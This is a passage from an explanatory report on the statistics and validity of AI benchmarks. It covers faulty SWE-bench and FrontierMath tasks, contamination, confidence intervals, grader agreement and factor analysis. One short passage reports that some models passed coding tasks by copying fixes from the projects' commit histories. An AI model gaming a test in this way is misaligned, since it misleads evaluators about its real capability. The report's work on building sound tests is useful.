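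In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In one, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the report, so a working solution that used any other name failed. A further 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the report did not describe. For example, one pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

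The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and such tasks are more likely to be faulty. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the set, the lowest share consistent with OpenAI's judgements. Brand and Denain had estimated only 5% to 10%, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that none of five leading systems had solved. They deliberately used a strict standard, so the gap suggests that competent reviewers disagree about how much a solver should be able to infer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still repeats the lower estimate.

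Many faulty tasks survived three reviewers, any one of whom could remove a task, because the original pool was so poor that even a good filter would have missed many. The developers discarded about 1,160 of the 1,699 tasks and kept about 540. If 16.4% of those they kept were faulty, they missed about 88. If every task they discarded was faulty, they caught 93% of the faulty tasks. A standards body should therefore ask what share of the original tasks was faulty as well as how carefully people filtered them.

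OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder and more varied and to use code that models had not seen (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but had not yet audited its tasks as it had audited those in SWE-bench Verified. When it did, it retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

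Some tests were again too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review, so a certifier who relied on agents alone could miss many false passes. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, which may also contain faults. A separate audit of all the tasks, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% as unsolvable as written. That is fairly close to OpenAI's figure, given that the audit's range leaves out tests that are too lenient.

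The top score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every task that the agent review considered sound would give a score of only 72.6%, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks. Lenient tests account for some of these passes, and shortcuts may account for others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every later change to the code. Testers can prevent this by deleting the later history and blocking network access, as Epoch AI does in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified.

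Even a sound test measures only what it was designed to measure. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would refuse some of the fixes that pass SWE-bench, but that finding concerns performance outside the test.

### Looking for contamination

The February audit also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible, which is hard to explain by skill. One task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model wrote in its working notes that a parameter of that name had appeared around version 4.1 of Django.

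To test whether models had seen the tasks before, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some original fixes or exact details of the descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it does not estimate how much this raises scores.

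A later result raised the same question. The forum discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the 82 flawed tasks were unsolvable, a model could not legitimately score above 83.6%, so this one must have passed more than 50 of them. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed from each project's conventions what the tests would require. OpenAI's reviewers may also have wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

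Anthropic tried to rule out memory as an explanation for its new model's scores. According to *SWE-bench*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the model, a version of Claude rated how likely each fix was to come from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspect fixes, and the new model kept its lead whether the cut-off was stricter or looser. This is useful evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against the kind of memory in the Django example, where a model recalls the name that the tests require and writes the rest itself.

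*Benchmark Contamination*, a companion summary, describes the different remedies Anthropic used for other benchmarks. Most of the material in a test on reading scientific charts had appeared in the training data, so Anthropic wrote 100 altered questions. All the models did slightly better on these than on the originals, which suggests that memory had not helped much. Anthropic could not easily write equivalent questions for a third test, so it left that score out. Certifiers may often have to leave scores out too. Roig cites a 2024 survey in which only nine of 30 prominent models came with information on the overlap between training and test data.

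A contaminated task falls outside the bug-fixing team's definition of the capability, since "unfamiliar" means that the model did not see the fix during training. The safest tasks are private ones from after the training cutoff, and the team would need to replace them for each new generation of models.

### When private, expert-written tasks are wrong

Keeping tasks secret does not make them correct, however. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians, had others vet, and kept mostly private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after people checked them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed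 12, which left 338.

How a faulty problem can be repaired depends on the kind of error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January Epoch found faults in two of the hardest problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the saved answers. The other was in the wording, so the models had answered the wrong question and Epoch had to run them again on the corrected problem. It did this only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

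Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the June correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The faulty version would therefore have been adequate for a researcher who only wanted to know which model is better, but not for a certifier, who has to compare scores with a fixed pass mark.

### What faulty tasks do to a pass mark

In the invented example, faulty tasks change whether the system passes. The team's pool contains 220 tasks, and in 20 of them the hidden checks reject correct fixes. The system solves 170 of the 200 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. With the faulty tasks left in, it scores 170 out of 220, or 77%, and fails the 80% mark. With them removed, the same 170 solved tasks give it a score of 170 out of 200, or 85%, and it passes.

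Removing the faulty tasks also changes the mix of tasks in the test. Nine of the 20 involved bugs that run through several files, as the blueprint table shows, perhaps because such bugs are harder to describe and to check. Without those nine, multi-file bugs make up 12% of the test instead of the planned 15%. The system in the skills example, which lacked only the ability to trace such bugs, would still score about 85% on the 200 remaining tasks, but 82% with the planned weights. Repairing the checks and grading the saved fixes again would avoid this distortion. If that is impractical, the team can write replacement tasks or restore the planned weights when it calculates the score.

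An audit can also bias the result. A developer whose system has just missed the pass mark has an incentive to look for faults only in the tasks it failed. If reviewers examine only those tasks, their corrections can only raise its score. The team should therefore write down the rules for removing and repairing tasks before it sees the results, apply them to passes and failures alike, and publish the scores from before and after the changes.

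## Scoring, repeatability and measurement error

Even if all 200 tasks are sound, 85% is an estimate of what the bug-fixing system can do. The team would probably have got a different score if it had drawn other tasks, run the same tasks again, put the model in another harness or graded the fixes another way. The team needs separate data to estimate each of these sources of error.

| Source of error | What might have been different | How to estimate the effect |
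|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The team draws another 200 bugs of the same kinds | A confidence interval based on how results vary across tasks and repositories |
| Runs | The same system tries the same tasks again | Several runs of every task |
| Harness | The same model works with other prompts, tools or limits | Several models, each in several harnesses, on the same tasks |
| Grader | Somebody or something else judges the same fixes | Two graders, including a human expert, who judge the same sample separately |

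### The interval around 85%

Evaluators usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true success rate in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest formula relies on the normal distribution, or bell curve:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

In this formula, *p̂* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For 170 passes out of 200, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the interval is 80.1% to 89.9%, which is entirely above the proposed pass mark of 80%, though only just.

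Statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, which behaves better with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%. With *z* = 1.96, it is:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The system passed 170 of 200 tasks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 79.4% to 89.3%. The interval contains every true pass rate that fits reasonably well with the observed result, and its lower end falls below the 80% mark. A system with a true rate of exactly 80% would pass 160 tasks on average, and between 149 and 171 about 95% of the time. Since 170 is within that range, the team cannot rule out a true rate of 80%. The system would have needed 172 passes to clear the mark.

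A certifier concerned only about scores that are too high could use a one-sided 95% Wilson bound, which puts the true rate above 80.4%. The same 170 passes clear the mark under two defensible methods and miss it under another, so the team has to choose its method before it sees the result. The normal formula is the weakest choice for small tests, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper whose title is a warning against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

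### Tasks from the same repository

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but bugs from one repository share code, conventions and automated checks. A system that copes with one of them is more likely to cope with the next. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and adjust the variance (the square of the standard error) by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks per repository and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a repository. With 10 tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9, so the 200 tasks provide as much information as about 105 independent ones. The normal interval, which is the more generous of the two, widens to about 78.2% to 91.8%, and its lower bound no longer clears the pass mark.

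The team estimates the correlation by comparing success rates across repositories. If repositories made no difference, chance would give these rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to about 16. This estimate is rough with only 20 repositories, so the team should also report the interval under a somewhat higher correlation.

Adding tasks from the same repositories helps less than adding tasks from new ones. If the team doubled its test to 400 tasks by taking 20 from each repository, the test would be equivalent to 138 independent tasks, compared with 211 if it took 10 from each of 40 repositories. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from Django. At the same correlation, its design effect would exceed 10, so it would be equivalent to fewer than 50 independent tasks for a claim about Python projects in general.

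### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

These intervals matter only if the claim extends beyond the 200 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of tasks in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all potential tasks similar to those. A certificate that a system can fix bugs in unfamiliar software is a claim about generalised accuracy.

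The best estimate of a system's accuracy may be 85% both on the benchmark and on the wider population of tasks, but the estimate for the wider population is more uncertain. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because results vary between runs on a fixed set of tasks, while generalised accuracy also depends on which tasks were sampled. Two systems can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without firm evidence that they differ on the wider population.

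The report recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of regression common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It predicts the chance of success from fixed effects, such as which system is running, and random effects, such as how hard each task happens to be. A simple model of this family for the bug-fixing test would be:

*y*ᵢⱼᵣ ~ Bernoulli(*p*ᵢⱼ)

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *θ*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₖ

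*u*ᵢ ~ N(0, *σ*ᵤ²), *v*ₖ ~ N(0, *σ*ᵥ²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *y*ᵢⱼᵣ is 1 if system *j* solves task *i* on run *r*, and 0 if it fails;
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of that success, and "Bernoulli" means a single draw with that probability;
- *θ*ⱼ is the ability of system *j*;
- *u*ᵢ is how much easier or harder task *i* is than a typical task in its repository;
- *v*ₖ is how much easier or harder the tasks in repository *k*, the one that task *i* comes from, are than average;
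- N(0, *σ*²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *σ*², so *σ*ᵤ² and *σ*ᵥ² measure how widely difficulty varies between tasks and between repositories.

The logarithm converts a probability into log-odds, which can take any value. If *σ*ᵤ were 2 and repositories made no difference, a system with a generalised accuracy of 85% would solve a task of average difficulty about 94% of the time and one a standard deviation harder about 68% of the time. The analyst obtains generalised accuracy from a fitted model by averaging the probability of success over the whole distribution of difficulties, not just over the tasks in the test.

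Keller and colleagues tried GLMMs on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual formula gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy because it treated differences between fixed questions as uncertainty. The usual intervals were valid for generalised accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed them, and a GLMM narrowed them further while giving similar estimates of accuracy.

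The simulations are stronger evidence that these narrower intervals are right than the results from real models, where the analysts didn't know the true accuracy and could only compare interval widths. A GLMM also needs more assumptions. The one above assumes that a hard task is harder by the same amount, in log-odds, for every system. That would be wrong for the system in the earlier example that lacked only the skill of tracing faults across files. NIST claims the gain in precision only when the statistical model is well specified.

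The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels hardly matched the models' results, with nearly the same median difficulty at all three labelled levels. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the labels were poor. A certifier who wants a test with a fixed share of hard tasks therefore can't rely on the writers' labels alone.

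### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A GLMM also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions.

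The average does not show this difference, and it would not show it in the bug-fixing test either. The three hypothetical systems below each have an 85% chance of success on a task picked at random.

| System | Chance on each task | At least one success in five tries | Success in all five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% on every task | Over 99.9% | 44% |
| B | 100% on 140 tasks, 50% on 60 | 99% | 71% |
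| C | 100% on 170 tasks, 0% on 30 | 85% | 85% |

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of solving task *i* on one try, and tries are independent, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over the tasks and pass^k is the average of *p*ᵢᵏ. A firm that can make five attempts at a fix and recognise a good one benefits from a high pass@k, while a firm that applies fixes automatically needs a high pass^k. A developer may show its pass@k next to a competitor's single-try score, so a test standard has to state the number of tries and what counts as success.

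Five runs per task are enough to tell these systems apart roughly, but one is not. Statistical models can extract more information from the same five runs. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a mixture model fitted to five runs per task closely tracked a reference based on 80.

Extra runs also narrow the interval, up to a limit. For system B, ignoring repositories, five runs per task would narrow the normal interval for generalised accuracy from 80.1%–89.9% to about 81.4%–88.6%. Unlimited runs would narrow it only to 81.8%–88.2%, because the 200 tasks are still a sample. Extra runs wouldn't narrow system C's interval, because its results never change.

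Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for repeated runs in response to NIST's January draft on benchmark evaluations. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with over 500 benchmark runs and five runs per task. The researchers define reliability more broadly than the repeatability of a score, and use twelve metrics to cover four areas: consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, predictability (whether a system can predict its own failures) and safety (how much harm its failures cause).

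An earlier version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The final conference version (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 models on two benchmarks and again finds only small gains in reliability. The run outcomes are empirical, but the overall score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and other weights could give a different trend.

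Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently a system repeats its successes and failures. They take each task's observed success rate *p̂*ₜ over the repeated runs and average (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)² across tasks. A task that the system always solves or always fails scores 1, and one it solves half the time scores 0. Using true success rates instead of observed ones, the three invented systems would score 0.49, 0.70 and 1.

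The consistency score depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. A system with an average success rate of 85% cannot score below 0.49, and one that fails every task scores a perfect 1. The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. Over five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. A certifier should therefore consider consistency alongside accuracy and compare only systems tested with the same number of runs.

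Princeton University asked NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. The researchers call their findings preliminary, but the arithmetic above supports repeated runs whether or not the trend they report holds. Their comment also notes that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, distorted the results. Predictability scores improved for almost every system when they removed tasks with known errors, because the faulty answer key had made systems look overconfident when they were confident and correct.

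### How much the harness contributes

To estimate the effect of the harness, evaluators have to run several models in more than one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers maintain. The data covered 54 models (counting different reasoning settings as different models) and 13 harnesses. With a GLMM, they split the variation in results into parts and calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

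*R* = *σ*²(M) / [*σ*²(M) + *σ*²(IM)/*n*(I) + *σ*²(MA)/*n*(A) + *σ*²(e)/(*n*(I) × *n*(A))]

*R* runs from 0 to 1. *σ*²(M) is the variance from lasting differences between models, *σ*²(IM) is the variance from models being better at particular tasks, *σ*²(MA) is the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and *σ*²(e) is the remaining variance. The test has *n*(I) tasks and *n*(A) harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by *n*(I). If *σ*²(MA) were half of *σ*²(M) and the test used two harnesses, *R* could never exceed 0.8, however many tasks the test had.

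On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. They used a statistical model to estimate these figures from observed attempts, and projected that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of ranking models by at most about 0.10. The estimates for individual benchmarks are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses and none had more than three.

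The bug-fixing team can avoid much of this problem by certifying the model and harness together, because differences between harnesses then no longer count as error. But reliable rankings do not guarantee that a percentage is precise enough to compare with a pass mark. Hardy and colleagues found that the actual scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

### Agreement between graders

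Suppose that the team considers using an AI model as the grader in place of the hidden checks. A developer and the model separately judge the same 200 fixes:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Developer rejects | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 fixes, or 85%, which sounds respectable. But a grader that accepted every fix without reading it would also agree with the developer 85% of the time. When most answers fall in one category, two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

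*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same overall acceptance rate but judged at random. The expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The grader that accepts everything would get a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance.

A certifier needs more than kappa, because kappa treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. In the table, the model accepts 20 of the 30 fixes that the developer rejects, which raises the score from 85% to 90%. The team should report both error rates and check them separately for each system, since a grader may be more lenient towards some styles of answer.

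*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports how far automated graders can fall short of people. In a preprint by Gurram, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835, but a grader that searched answers for expected text agreed with them at only 0.049. A single AI model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.567 and a panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding judges did not help. Human ratings are not always a reliable standard either. In another preprint, three psychiatrists who rated AI answers on mental health agreed less than chance would predict on one measure. A model grader can't resolve that disagreement, because the raters do not share a definition of a good answer.

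Cohen's kappa suits two graders who both judge every item. Caban recommends related measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, for larger or changing panels, missing ratings or graded scales. Caban also proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 when scores are used to decide on deployment or compliance, though this threshold was not derived specifically for AI.

A program that applies one fixed rule avoids disagreement between graders, but it repeats the same mistakes every time. A rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital. The hidden checks in the bug-fixing test can fail in the same way, so the team still needs developers to judge a sample of fixes.

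### Whether errors compound

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 of them (47%) reported no measure of grader agreement that corrects for chance. Caban and three AI models coded the papers separately and agreed well on this point (alpha 0.834). Caban also reports that about 80% of the papers used a mismatched or incomplete measure or none at all. That figure is less reliable, because the coders' alpha was only 0.549 and their individual figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so neither percentage describes the field as a whole.

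The survey is empirical, but the paper's central formula is a conceptual model:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ is the validity of the tasks, *V*₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ is the validity of the grading, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic that assumes independent errors, and does not calculate a total for any real benchmark because none has a suitable value for *V*₃. For SWE-bench, the paper sets *V*₁ at 0.59 and *V*₂ at 1, but the resulting ceiling of 0.295 is hypothetical because it assumes a *V*₃ of 0.50.

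The product of these inputs is also hard to interpret. The 0.59 comes from a finding that stronger checks changed 41% of the entries on one SWE-bench leaderboard, which does not mean that 41% of the tasks were invalid. For τ-bench, the paper combines a fault rate from airline tasks with data on simulated users from retail tasks. The paper sensibly warns that several moderate errors can add up to a large one, but a certifier could not use the product to adjust a score.

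The bug-fixing team can calculate more directly how grading errors affect the score. Suppose that developers recheck 60 randomly chosen passes and find three of them wrong, and that all 30 failures were genuine. The best estimate of real fixes falls from 170 to about 162, or 81% of the tasks. But three errors in 60 are compatible with a true error rate from 1.7% to 13.7%, so the system may have fixed between 73% and 84% of these 200 bugs. That range doesn't include any error from the choice of tasks. The developers would have to recheck more passes to narrow it.

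## Testing whether the scores reflect one capability or several

The 85% on the invented bug-fixing test is an average over four kinds of fault. Reporting it as an average doesn't require assuming that the test measures a single capability. But the team wants a certificate that names one capability, which makes sense only if systems that do better on one kind of fault tend to do better on the others. Otherwise the same 85% could come from a system that is fairly good at everything or from one that lacks one particular skill, as in the earlier skills example.

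The team cannot tell from one system's results whether the scores reflect one capability or several, because it has to see whether scores on different kinds of fault rise and fall together across systems. Suppose it tests 80 more systems and calculates the correlation between their success rates for each pair of fault types.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis tries to explain many correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

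*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one system's scores, *f* is the list of its values on the factors, and *L* is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The remainder, *e*, is the part of each score that is specific to that test, including random error. With one factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.63.

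In the invented data, wrong results and crashes, the two simpler kinds, correlate at 0.8 with each other. So do multi-file faults and package conflicts, the two complicated kinds. Each simpler kind correlates at only 0.4 with each complicated kind. The best-fitting single factor, by least squares, loads 0.73 on all four kinds and so predicts that every correlation is 0.53. This is 0.27 too low for the two correlations of 0.8 and 0.13 too high for the four of 0.4. Two factors that correlate at 0.5 with each other would reproduce all six correlations exactly.

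Analysts summarise such misfit with several indices. The standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between actual and predicted correlations, and here it is about 0.15. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the tests are unrelated, and a perfect fit scores 1. The root mean squared error of approximation (RMSEA) also measures error. By the conventions Kearns cites, a fit is acceptable if the CFI is at least 0.90 and the other two are at most 0.10. Kearns describes a real case of poor fit. Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to the results of 29 language models and got a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, which they attributed to their small sample.

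### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually starts from scores on whole tests, while item response theory starts from single tasks. Its three-parameter form extends the earlier formula for the chance of success, *P*, with the chance of a lucky guess, *c*:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

*θ* is still ability, *b* is difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates systems, but *b* is now on the same scale as *θ*. On a question with five options, *c*, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.2, so a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of success. On a bug-fixing task, a system can rarely guess the fix, so *c* is close to 0 and a system whose ability equals the difficulty has about a 50% chance.

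The usual version of the model assumes a single ability. Among systems of equal ability, success on one task should not predict success on another. If, among these systems, those that solve one multi-file bug also tend to solve the others, the model fits poorly and the test probably involves a second ability. Analysts can add abilities to the model, but they need more data to estimate them.

Another sign of poor fit is that stronger systems do no better on a task than weaker ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examines 567 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using results from 66 models. On one question, success correlated 0.84 with the score on the rest of the test. On two others, the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models with high overall scores did worse than weaker models.

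Patterns among tasks can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark is supposed to test simple deduction, with questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice. The researchers sorted the questions into three groups according to which ones models tended to get right together. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" questions into the third. The models' success therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, and a total score would not have shown this.

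### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A test should agree with other tests of the same capability (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of different capabilities (discriminant evidence). Bean and colleagues say a test should correlate with, and only with, tests of similar phenomena. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both kinds of evidence in one table, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, by measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods.

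Suppose the bug-fixing team also measures how well systems add new features, and grades both kinds of work with hidden checks and with developers' reviews. The correlations below are invented, and each measure's reliability is in brackets.

| | Bugs, checks | Features, checks | Bugs, review | Features, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, checks | (0.90) | | | |
| Features, checks | 0.72 | (0.80) | | |
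| Bugs, review | 0.66 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Features, review | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The two measures of bug-fixing correlate at 0.66, and the two measures of adding features correlate at 0.62. These correlations are encouraging because they are higher than the 0.50 and 0.48 between different capabilities graded by different methods. But different capabilities graded by the same method correlate even more strongly, at 0.72 and 0.70. The grading method seems to affect the scores more than the capability being tested does, so the table gives little support for certifying bug-fixing as a separate capability.

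Measurement error makes the case weaker still. Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them, so two noisy tests of one ability can look like tests of two. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

*r*(corrected) = *r*(observed) / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂) = 0.72 / √(0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.85

Without measurement error, scores for bug-fixing and adding features would share about 72% of their variance instead of the observed 52%. The same correction raises the correlation between the two measures of bug-fixing only to 0.75, which is about 56% shared variance.

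The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the second test's reliability were 0.60 instead of 0.80, it would rise to 0.98 and the two abilities would look almost identical. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If both tests ran in a harness that broke for the same systems, the shared failures would have inflated the uncorrected 0.72.

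### Model size as a rival explanation

When researchers apply these methods to AI models, they usually find that scores on almost all the tests correlate with each other. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They called it "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with general intelligence in people. But AI models, unlike people, can differ in size a thousandfold. Larger models trained on more data do better in fairly regular ways, which AI researchers call scaling laws, so a general factor might simply reflect size.

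In a master's thesis, Kearns tested whether scores reflect one capability or several, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between scores on different groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, so size accounted for only part of the correlation.

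The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model, which adds size to factor analysis. In simplified form:

*f* = *w* log(*n*) + *ε*

*x*′ = *Lf* + *e*

Here, *n* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and *w* is how strongly each capability depends on *n*. The term *ε* allows models of the same size to differ in capability. Kearns also transforms the scores into *x*′, so that they follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as capability grows.

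An ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size, but the thesis's own comparison does not support this. A model with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor broke up mainly because the curve changed.

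Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure how well a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. But the version without size fitted better on the absolute indices, with an RMSEA of 0.062 compared with 0.068. Both values are acceptable, so these indices don't establish what role size plays.

Kearns then compared the structured model with observational scaling laws, a method by Ruan and colleagues that reduces benchmark scores to a few components and uses them to predict other scores. Unlike factor analysis, this method does not separate out variation specific to each benchmark. Kearns left out one group of questions at a time, fitted the predictions to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the rest. The structured model had a lower average squared error (1.16 compared with 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 groups. However, the difference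 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one group, on temporal sequences. Both methods had much lower errors than predictions based on model size alone (3.56). The thesis shows that scores reflect more than model size, but it does not establish that its way of separating capabilities predicts better than observational scaling laws.

### When structure and prediction disagree

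In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examines the same question in leading commercial models, using release dates instead of model sizes, which are mostly secret. The data come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations, which count the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are meant to reflect paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work) and two customer-service tests from the τ-Bench family. Zhu asks whether these four measure anything that the academic tests do not.

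The structural test used parallel analysis, a common rule for choosing the number of factors. It calculates how much variance each successive dimension of the scores accounts for, called its eigenvalue, and keeps only dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57. The rule therefore kept one factor, and it did so again after Zhu adjusted for release date. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

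When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same factor. A harder command-line test and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded mainly on that factor, which makes it difficult to call it an economic factor.

For the predictive test, Zhu left out one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77.1% of the variance. Three factors explained 80.8%, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). By this test, the scores reflect more than one dimension.

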